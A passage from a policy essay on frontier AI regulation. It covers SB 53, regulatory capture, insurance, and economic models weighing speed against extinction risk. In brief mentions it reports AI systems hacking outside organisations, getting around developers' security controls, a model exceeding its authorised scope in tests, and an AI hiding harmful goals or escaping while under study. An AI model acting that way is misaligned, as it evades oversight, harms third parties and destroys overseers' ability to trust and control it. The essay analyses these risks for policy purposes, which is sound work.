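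The penalties are small too. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can seek them, according to McGuireWoods (2025). If complying cost $10 million a year, a company that cared only about money could find it cheaper to break the law, unless the attorney general found many violations. Embarrassment may well deter large companies more than the fines do.

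### The first year of California's law

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. In February its author, Scott Wiener, said it was too soon to judge the law's effectiveness, as Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reports.

Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not apply to the attack on Hugging Face. Newsom had vetoed Wiener's broader bill, SB 1047, two years earlier, and Wiener called settling for the narrower law a mistake.

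In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). It wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for attempts to breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI also wanted to require developers to stop models from getting around the developers' own security controls. These changes would close much of the gap. The request is also some evidence that the law's costs are not crippling OpenAI, which would otherwise be unlikely to ask for a stronger version.

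The public may learn little about how companies have changed their behaviour. Every three months, large developers must send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, according to the National Law Review, but these summaries do not have to be public. California will not begin publishing information about safety incidents until 2027, and it will combine the reports and remove the companies' names. Because the law covers so few companies, the state may struggle to keep them anonymous without leaving out the details that would make the reports useful. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, stresses that how California implements the law will affect AI policy far beyond the state.

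There is also little European evidence. The Commission has had the power to fine developers for only a few months, so it is too early to know whether fines change what they do. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter of the voluntary code of practice and refused the chapters on transparency and copyright, which is slight evidence that it found the rules on catastrophic risk easiest to accept.

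### Baptists and bootleggers

Even cheap rules could be harmful if large companies used them to keep out competitors. In his essay for a16z, Andreessen draws a comparison with Prohibition, using an idea that the economist Bruce Yandle developed in the 1980s. Baptists and bootleggers wanted the same bans on alcohol for opposite reasons, so politicians could help the bootleggers while making the Baptists' moral arguments. In the AI version, people who fear extinction supply the moral case, and large developers help to write rules that only they can afford to follow.

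Andreessen thinks the bootleggers usually win, but his example, the Dodd-Frank Act, is weak evidence for this. The biggest banks grew after it passed, but that does not show that the law was the cause. Several had already bought failing rivals during the 2008 financial crisis, and small American banks had been disappearing since the 1980s.

GDPR provides better evidence of concentration. Janßen and colleagues cite work by Garrett Johnson and others, who found that websites used about 15% fewer outside technology suppliers shortly after the law took effect. The market for these suppliers became about 17% more concentrated, with Google gaining at the expense of smaller firms. This is what Andreessen's theory predicts. But the drop in supplier use was temporary, and Google could have benefited from the rules without lobbying for them.

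Frontier laws differ from GDPR because their thresholds put most of the burden on the largest companies. A bootlegger would want the opposite arrangement.

Exemptions for smaller companies can also leave out companies that pose serious risks. In 2018 Congress raised the size at which banks automatically faced the strictest supervision from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion, a change that Silicon Valley Bank had lobbied for. The bank, which had just over $200 billion, collapsed in 2023. An AI law that exempts companies with little revenue could similarly miss one that trains a very capable model.

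The companies' lobbying is also mostly evidence against Andreessen's theory. If large developers wanted regulation to protect them, they would probably have welcomed California's bills.

| Organisation | Bill | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | SB 53 | Supported it in September 2025 |
| OpenAI | SB 53 | Opposed it, then asked to strengthen it in August 2026 |
| CCIA | Connecticut's SB 5 | Asked the governor to veto it in May 2026 |

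Anthropic is the best candidate for a bootlegger. La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act* reports that the company said it would prefer federal rules but would not wait for Washington to agree on them. OpenAI's change of mind could also be self-interested, because a company that has to build expensive monitoring after an accident benefits if its rivals must pay for it too. However, the industry has put more effort into weakening rules than into obtaining them. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that SB 53 lost provisions on safety and liability after lobbying by technology companies. SB 53 also doesn't require the outside audits that Wiener's earlier bill would have. Getting weaker rules for everyone is another kind of regulatory capture, and it is at least as serious a problem for anyone worried about extinction.

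Alexander also answers the suspicion that companies invented the danger by citing what individuals have said and done. Amodei was discussing the risk of superintelligence with Yudkowsky in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when he did not work in technology. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he warned on a podcast about a race between developers and hoped they could learn to cooperate. Alexander also points to people who gave up money to issue warnings, such as Kokotajlo, who risked about $2 million in OpenAI shares by refusing to sign a promise not to criticise the company.

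This is strong evidence that the warnings are sincere, but it does not fully answer Andreessen, who says that even genuine Baptists can provide cover for bootleggers. Someone can believe in a danger for ten years and still favour rules that suit their company. Money can also distort the views of people who dismiss the danger, including Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI start-ups. Examining what a rule would do to a company's rivals is therefore more useful than speculating about its founder's motives.

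### What researchers could measure

No study has measured whether any AI rule reduces existential risk, and counting catastrophes could not show it. If a law halved the yearly risk of extinction from 0.2% to 0.1%, humanity's chance of surviving the next decade would rise from about 98% to 99%. This would be an enormous benefit, but humanity would most likely survive the decade with or without the law.

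Researchers could instead measure things that ought to make a catastrophe less likely:

- how many days pass between an AI system breaking out of a test and its developer noticing, and then between the developer noticing and the victim finding out
- what share of dangerous faults outside auditors find that the developer had missed, and how many the developer fixes before release
- how often new models break rules in tests that their developers have never seen
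- whether a hired team of hackers can steal a model from its developer's computers

OpenAI's delays in reporting the Hugging Face and Medicare breaches already provide a baseline for comparison. If such delays became shorter after a reporting law took effect, the law would be partly responsible.

The effect of frontier AI laws would be difficult to measure. Aghion and colleagues could compare thousands of firms on either side of a regulatory threshold, but only a handful of companies train frontier models. Comparing states would not help much, because the same developers operate in all of them. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists three states with frontier laws (California, New York and Illinois), and OpenAI is unlikely to train a separate model for each. Researchers would probably have to study individual companies before and after a law, using their internal records.

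Some measures could also mislead. If reported incidents doubled in the year after a law passed, AI systems might have become more dangerous, or companies might have stopped hiding failures. Hidden tests avoid part of this problem if officials keep them secret and models do not recognise them.

### Insurance

Insurers lose money when they misjudge risk, so they have their own reason to measure it well. This makes compulsory insurance attractive to people who distrust both AI companies and government regulators. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when such insurance would reduce harm. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, but the company did not fund the research.

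Suppose a developer has $5 billion in assets, and each year its model has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing $20 billion in damage. The expected damage is $20 million a year, but the developer can lose only what it owns, so its own expected loss is only $5 million. A precaution that halves the risk is therefore worth $2.5 million a year to the developer and $10 million to society. If the law made the developer insure the full $20 billion, and the insurer charged a premium equal to the expected damage, the precaution would cut that premium by $10 million a year.

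Insurance can also make people careless, since somebody else will pay for their mistakes, a problem economists call moral hazard. Insurers limit it by inspecting customers, making them pay part of any loss, and refusing to cover those who ignore safety standards. According to Trout, insurance reduces harm overall only when these measures prevent more harm than the carelessness causes. Critics have found cases where the measures fell short because insurers cut prices to win customers or encouraged them to treat safety requirements as a formality and hide information.

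Trout expects insurance to work best for rare disasters that hurt bystanders. Companies soon lose business if their products injure customers, but they may lose very little by endangering strangers. He therefore recommends a narrow requirement that the few largest developers insure against catastrophes, which ordinary policies usually exclude. A single specialised insurer, preferably a mutual (one owned by its customers), would cover these developers. A developer could not satisfy the requirement by setting up an insurer that covered only itself.

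The American nuclear power industry has a similar arrangement. Private insurers cover about the first $500 million of damage from an accident, and all reactor owners share the cost above that, up to a total of about $16 billion. Each owner therefore has a financial reason to care about safety at the others' plants. But the law caps the industry's liability at that total, and the Fukushima disaster in Japan has cost more than ten times as much.

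Accelerationists might prefer an insurer to a government agency, because competition or profit could discourage an insurer from demanding pointless precautions. Under Trout's proposal, however, a developer that could not get insurance could not legally operate, so a single insurer would have much of the power of a licensing agency. If the largest developers owned that insurer, they could use it to keep out new rivals. Andreessen's objection to cartels would apply more strongly to this arrangement than to SB 53.

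Insurance is also least useful against extinction, after which no insurer could pay out. It could still help indirectly if the precautions that prevent a $20 billion accident, such as better monitoring of AI agents, also make extinction less likely. But an AI that successfully hid harmful goals would never cause the small accidents that insurers learn from, so its developer would probably pay a low premium.

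## Weighing faster progress against the risk

An insurer would charge a developer for the risk that its model causes deaths, but regulators pay nothing for delaying a model that might have prevented deaths. Andreessen thinks people should count those deaths too. He argues in his manifesto that slowing AI leads to deaths that AI could have prevented, and he calls these deaths "a form of murder".

Accelerationists are right that if AI brings cures forward, delaying it would let some patients die who could have been saved, even though nobody could identify them. But extinction would kill the same patients along with everyone else, so the argument depends on how many lives faster progress would save and how much it would raise the risk of extinction.

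### The cost of a year's delay

An invented example puts both kinds of death on the same scale. About 60 million people die each year, out of roughly 8.2 billion alive. Suppose advanced AI would eventually prevent a share *f* of those deaths, and a law delays it by a year. The delay costs *f* × 60 million lives. If it also reduces the chance of extinction, it saves on average that reduction multiplied by 8.2 billion. The two are equal when the reduction is

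*f* × 60 million / 8.2 billion = *f* × 0.73 percentage points

If AI would prevent every death (*f* = 1), the delay is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk by more than 0.73 percentage points, for example from 5% to below 4.27%. If AI would prevent one death in ten (*f* = 0.1), equivalent to more than half of all cancer deaths, a cut of 0.073 points, or about one chance in 1,400, is enough.

So Andreessen's claim can be true even if the delay prevents more deaths than it causes. But someone who thinks the total risk is 0.5% and expects AI to end nearly all deaths should reject the delay, even if it would remove the whole risk.

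Most people die of diseases of old age, so *f* could approach 1 only if AI slowed ageing itself. New drugs also need clinical trials. If trials are the main holdup for a cure, delaying AI by a year might postpone the cure by only a few months.

Counting years of life instead of lives usually favours caution. If a cure gives each patient ten more years, while extinction takes 40 from the average person, the threshold falls to a quarter of its former level, or *f* × 0.18 points. But if AI stopped ageing, an 80-year-old would have as much to gain as an eight-year-old, and the threshold would return to 0.73 points.

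Counting future generations lowers the threshold further. If extinction would also prevent ten future lives for every person now alive, and each counts as much as a present life, the threshold is *f* × 0.067 points.

### How much risk extra wealth is worth

AI might also make people much richer. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how large a risk of extinction this would justify. In his simplest model, using AI makes consumption per person grow at a rate *g*, but each year of use carries a risk of extinction *δ*. After *T* years, consumption has grown by a factor of e^(*gT*), and the chance that humanity has survived is e^(−*δT*). Society should stop using AI when

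*v* = *g* / *δ*

Here *v* is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. In the United States it is about $250,000 / $40,000, or roughly 6. It rises as people get richer, because extra consumption benefits them less and they would lose more by dying.

With growth of 10% and a yearly risk of 1%, society should continue until *v* reaches 10. How long that takes depends on *γ*, which measures how fast the value of extra consumption falls.

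| Value of extra consumption | Years of AI use | Growth in consumption | Total risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls slowly (*γ* = 1) | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| Falls faster (*γ* = 2) | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| Falls faster still (*γ* = 3) | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

When *γ* is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. When it is 2 or more, wellbeing has a ceiling, so even infinite wealth cannot justify a large gamble. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, *g* / *δ* is 5, which is below 6, so society should not use the AI at all, whatever the value of *γ*.

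Jones made up the 1% and 2%, so these results are a poor basis for a law. But they show why getting richer is, by itself, a weak reason for people in rich countries to risk extinction. Poorer people have more to gain from higher consumption, so they could reasonably accept a larger risk.

Longer lives are a much better reason to accept the risk than higher consumption, because another ten healthy years add far more to a comfortable life than a fourth television does. In slides for a later talk, Jones (2025) finds that even when *γ* is 3, a one-off extinction risk of about 25% is acceptable if AI halves death rates. Dying of cancer is as bad for a patient as being killed by AI, so the total risk of dying is what matters.

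This supports Andreessen's argument about medicine, but it does not show that a testing law would be a mistake. Jones compares using AI with never using it, whereas a country that delays AI by six months would still get the cures six months later. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma'*, extends the model to include pauses. He later corrected an error in his code, and in the corrected version pausing is the better choice in some cases.

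### What safety is worth

Governments can also spend money on making AI safer while development continues. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, starts from the roughly $10 million at which American agencies value a life. At that price, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the country produces per person in a year. If *s* is the share of national income to spend, his rule is

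*s* / (1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life, measured in years of consumption, is about 180. With deliberately low guesses of 0.01 for both effectiveness and the risk, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%, which would be more than $500 billion a year in the United States. Jones's main scenario gives 15.8% of national income, without counting future generations. For comparison, he estimates that Americans gave up nearly 4% of national income during the Covid-19 pandemic to deal with a 0.3% risk of death.

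Nobody has measured how effective such spending would be, and it would be pointless if it did not reduce the risk. But even if it were only one hundredth as effective as Jones's low guess, the formula would justify roughly $5 billion a year. A handful of developers would be unlikely to spend that much on publishing safety reports and hiring auditors. An accelerationist could accept this and still oppose delay, since the government can pay for safety research without slowing developers down.

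### Bostrom's surgical patient

Bostrom, whose earlier work did much to make people worry about superintelligence, has recently made a case for speed. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares humanity to a patient considering risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise be fatal, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and nearly everyone now alive will be dead within a century unless medicine improves dramatically.

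Bostrom counts only the interests of people who already exist. He gives the average person 40 more years without superintelligence. If it gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately with a probability *x* of killing everyone is then better than never launching it if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

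The 97% figure is less useful than it looks, because few opponents of rapid development want to wait forever. A better question is how long to wait while safety research reduces the risk. If *m*₀ is the current yearly death rate, *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch, and *r* the rate at which the risk falls, Bostrom's formula amounts to waiting until the risk reaches

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

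*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these waiting times:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

Waiting is pointless if research achieves nothing, and a long wait is unnecessary if it works quickly. The longest delays come in between.

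Bostrom's method supports much longer delays than his table suggests, because his formula overstates how many people would die during a short delay. To give people 40 more years on average, he assumes a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, which implies about 205 million deaths in the first year. The real number is about 60 million, because most people with decades left to live are unlikely to die next year. If the risk falls by 10% a year, his death rate makes it worth launching once the risk is below about 19%, but the real death rate lowers that cut-off to about 6%. If the risk starts at 20%, people should then wait roughly ten years instead of eight months.

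The results also depend on how much people care about their own distant future. With a 50% risk and no safety progress, discounting each later year by 3% changes the best choice from launching immediately to never launching.

Bostrom's more detailed models support developing superintelligence quickly and then pausing for a few months or years before releasing it widely, because researchers can learn most from the finished system. Safety tests can shorten or lengthen the wait. In one scenario they cut the average wait from 6.3 years to 4.2, because good results justify an earlier launch. In another they double it from 1.5 years to 3 and reduce the risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%.

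The advice to pause late has two problems. A dangerous system might escape while researchers are studying it, and a rival has the most to gain by continuing if the pause comes just before release. Bostrom also warns that a badly designed pause could move the work into military laboratories or become permanent. He does not claim that his models support any particular policy.

People also differ in how much they stand to gain from speed. An 80-year-old with heart disease may not live to benefit from a safer launch of superintelligence in ten years, but a healthy student probably will. If medicine could slow ageing without superintelligence, both could wait longer. Bostrom accepts this but does not estimate how likely such medicine is.

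### When speed lowers the total risk

Accelerationists can also argue that speed makes extinction less likely. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, consider a world passing through dangerous stages of technology on its way to safer ones. They multiply each stage's yearly risk by the number of years spent there, then add the results. If the sum is *X*, the chance of survival is e^(−*X*).

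Suppose a stage has a 1% yearly risk and lasts 20 years. Humanity then has an 82% chance of surviving it. If technology advances twice as fast, the stage lasts ten years and, at the same yearly risk, the chance rises to 90%. Stopping in the middle would be the worst choice, because the risk would continue indefinitely.

This reasoning works for dangers that persist while a technology exists, such as a released model that criminals can use to design pathogens until better vaccines arrive. It works less well for dangers that come from each new step, such as training an AI system that nobody understands. The fear of a misaligned superintelligence is mainly about this second kind of danger. If progress goes twice as fast, developers take twice as many steps a year for half as long, so in the simplest case the total risk stays the same. The risk could also rise if running several dangerous experiments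 at once is riskier than running them one after another.

The argument also gives little support to opponents of regulation, because Trammell and Aschenbrenner reach their more optimistic results by assuming that governments regulate optimally. In their model, people give up more consumption to protect their lives as they become richer. Congress seems closer to setting policy on a fixed timetable. Under such a timetable, technology can advance faster than policy, and acceleration may reduce a good chance of long-term survival to zero.

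### Time to learn

Whether it is better to wait also depends on how people learn about a danger. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman study a technology whose harm is hard to reverse once many industries have adopted it. If society learns about the danger over time, it should adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later. It may even be better to adopt a technology more slowly when it improves more quickly, if the possible damage grows along with the benefits.

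Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, contrasts this result with work by Joshua Gans, in which people learn by using the technology and faster adoption is generally better. Suppose a new technology has a 90% chance of being safe and worth $100 billion, and a 10% chance of doing $500 billion of permanent damage. Adopting it now is worth $40 billion on average. If waiting a year would reveal whether it is safe and cost a tenth of the benefit, waiting is worth $81 billion. But if only adoption can reveal the danger, waiting is worth just $31 billion.

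Companies discover many ordinary faults in an AI model only when millions of people use it, but they would not want to release a superintelligence to find out whether it was misaligned. Releasing weaker models while holding back the most capable ones would give companies much of the same experience with less danger.

Nobody knows how fast safety research would reduce the risk during a delay. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks whether a government could promise both to keep the risk of catastrophe below about 1% a month and to delay no advance by more than 12 months, so that a foreign rival could not overtake it. The final stage of development takes 18 months at full speed, so the government has 30 months. Without new safety knowledge, the last model would carry 57 times the permitted risk, so research must halve the risk nearly six times. If all computing power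 goes to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, and the research takes about 17 months. If safety research is only half as productive as Gan assumes, it takes more than 34 months, and the government must break one of its promises.

One of Gan's policies devotes all computing power to safety first and starts capability research later. Because the stock of chips keeps growing, a company that starts a year late can follow its original schedule with an eighth of its computing power instead of half. Even if safety research is barely productive enough to allow this plan, the risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%, while customers lose 13% of the value they would have got from AI services over five years. But they would receive no services for the first two years, and few companies could survive that without public money. The 75% comes from the same AI Futures Project example as in Gan's models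 of competition, and nobody has measured how productive safety research is.

Gan's allocation paper describes an option that accelerationists might find easier to accept. If a company takes computing power for safety research from its customers rather than from capability research, no advance is delayed. In the main example, customers lose 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received during development, and the risk falls from 75% to 51%. That is still a terrible risk, but the example shows that more safety does not always require delay.

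### People who do not exist yet

In his 2003 essay "Astronomical Waste", Bostrom weighed speed against safety by counting everyone who might ever live. He concluded that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth delaying the settlement of space by even ten million years. The essay begins like an accelerationist argument. Stars are burning energy that future civilisations could use, so every second of delay wastes the resources for an enormous number of lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, and if humanity could use them for one billion, a delay of ten million years would waste only 1% of that time.

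Bostrom's 2026 paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, does not retract this argument, because it deliberately leaves out future generations. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, someone who appears to be Bostrom wrote that he would not argue that counting only existing people is the correct approach. Accelerationists who cite the 97% figure should mention this caveat.

Longtermism is the view that an action's effects on the far future are among the most important reasons for choosing it. Matthew Barnett, who co-founded Mechanize, a company working to automate jobs, calls his position pro-acceleration and rejects the longtermist case for delaying AI. He argues that nobody can predict a policy's effects over billions of years, and that people would never accept a devastating war today because of benefits calculated for the distant future.

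Extinction is partly an exception, because its effects last. If humans die out in 2050, there will be none in 3050, whatever the politics of the next thousand years would have been. But Barnett is right that surviving AI would not guarantee humanity a billion years. If other dangers carried a combined extinction risk of 0.1% a year, humanity could expect to last about another thousand years. At today's population, about 100 billion more people would live in that time, or 12 for each person now alive. Future generations would still matter a great deal, but not enough to justify a delay of ten million years.

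Barnett also points out that an AI that destroyed humanity, unlike an asteroid, might build a civilisation of its own. He would regard the deaths of 8 billion people as a disaster, but he does not think the rest of the future would be lost. The argument works only if he is more certain of this than he can be. If there is a 50% chance that AI successors would be conscious and have lives as valuable as ours, the expected loss of future value is halved but still astronomical. His doubts about prediction are a much stronger reply to Bostrom.

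His practical position is more moderate than his philosophy suggests. He would accept a one-year delay that cut the risk by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one. In the break-even example, a ten-year delay is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk by at least *f* × 7.3 points, so he is right to refuse the longer delay only if AI would prevent more than about 14% of deaths. He disagrees with supporters of regulation mainly about facts. He thinks the risk is very low and that delay would hardly reduce it, because aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthetics became safer through use.

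Counting only living people can encourage recklessness, though Jones's spending model shows that it does not always favour speed. In Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), humanity as a whole can rationally accept risks of a few percent, and people who care only about their own survival should accept even larger ones. Binder warns that sharing safety techniques with such people may not always reduce existential risk.

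### Four rules for a six-month delay

Suppose Congress is considering a law requiring developers to hold back their most capable new models for six months while outsiders test them. The surveys don't settle how large the risk is, so the choice depends partly on how legislators think people should act under uncertainty.

Using expected value means multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adding up the results for each option, and choosing the option with the highest total. Under the precautionary principle, a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for ignoring a threat of serious or irreversible harm. Permissionless innovation, a rule that the policy writer Adam Thierer has popularised, allows people to try new technologies unless someone makes a strong case that those technologies will do serious harm. The last rule is to keep options open by preferring choices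 that people can later reverse, which is the idea behind radical optionality.

Suppose, as an invented starting point, that releasing the models immediately carries a 1% risk of extinction, that testing and repairs would remove a tenth of that risk, and that AI would eventually prevent a tenth of all deaths. Delaying release for the testing and repairs would then lead to 3 million deaths that AI would have prevented, but would save 8.2 million lives on average.

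| Rule | Verdict | What would reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Delay | AI would prevent more than 27% of deaths, or testing would remove less than 3.7% of the risk, or the initial risk is below 0.37% |
| Precautionary principle | Delay | The delay itself threatens a catastrophe, for example by giving a reckless rival the lead |
| Permissionless innovation | Release | Strong evidence that these particular models are dangerous |
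| Keeping options open | Delay, with a fixed end date | The delay is likely to become permanent, or officials would ignore the test results |

Of these rules, only expected value can be used to calculate exactly how much evidence would change the answer, but it needs probabilities that nobody can supply with confidence. For example, if the law also gave a foreign rival time to catch up, and this raised the risk by more than about 0.06 percentage points, release would be better, but no survey or experiment can detect a difference that small. One alternative is to choose the option whose worst mistake is least bad. If the true risk were 20%, refusing the delay would lead to 164 million deaths on average, while an unnecessary delay would lead to at most 30 million, even if AI could prevent every death. This comparison favours testing, unless one can confidently rule out a risk that high.

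A mild form of the precautionary principle appears in the Rio Declaration, a 1992 international statement on the environment. It supports only cost-effective precautions, so applying it still requires most of a cost-benefit analysis. Stricter forms require developers to prove that a product is safe. Six months of tests could not prove that about a superintelligence, so the delay would have to continue. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that strict precaution forbids every option, because doing nothing is also dangerous. This objection is serious for AI, since a delay might leave people without a system that would have stopped a pandemic.

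Permissionless innovation has worked well for websites and phone apps, but like e/acc's argument from natural selection, it assumes that people survive the mistakes. Legislators who follow the rule can still consider evidence. A model like GPT-6.1 Astra, which failed to stay within its authorised scope in OpenAI's own tests, might already justify an exception. Without compulsory testing, however, the public might never learn of such results.

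Keeping options open seems to favour delay because a government can allow a model's release later but cannot reverse extinction. Andreessen could fairly reply that patients who die during the delay have no options left either. The argument for keeping options open is therefore most persuasive when the delay is short and the tests could change the decision. Congress has little control over how many deaths AI would prevent or what a rival does, but it can write an end date into the law, specify in advance which results would block a release, and let developers train their next models during testing.
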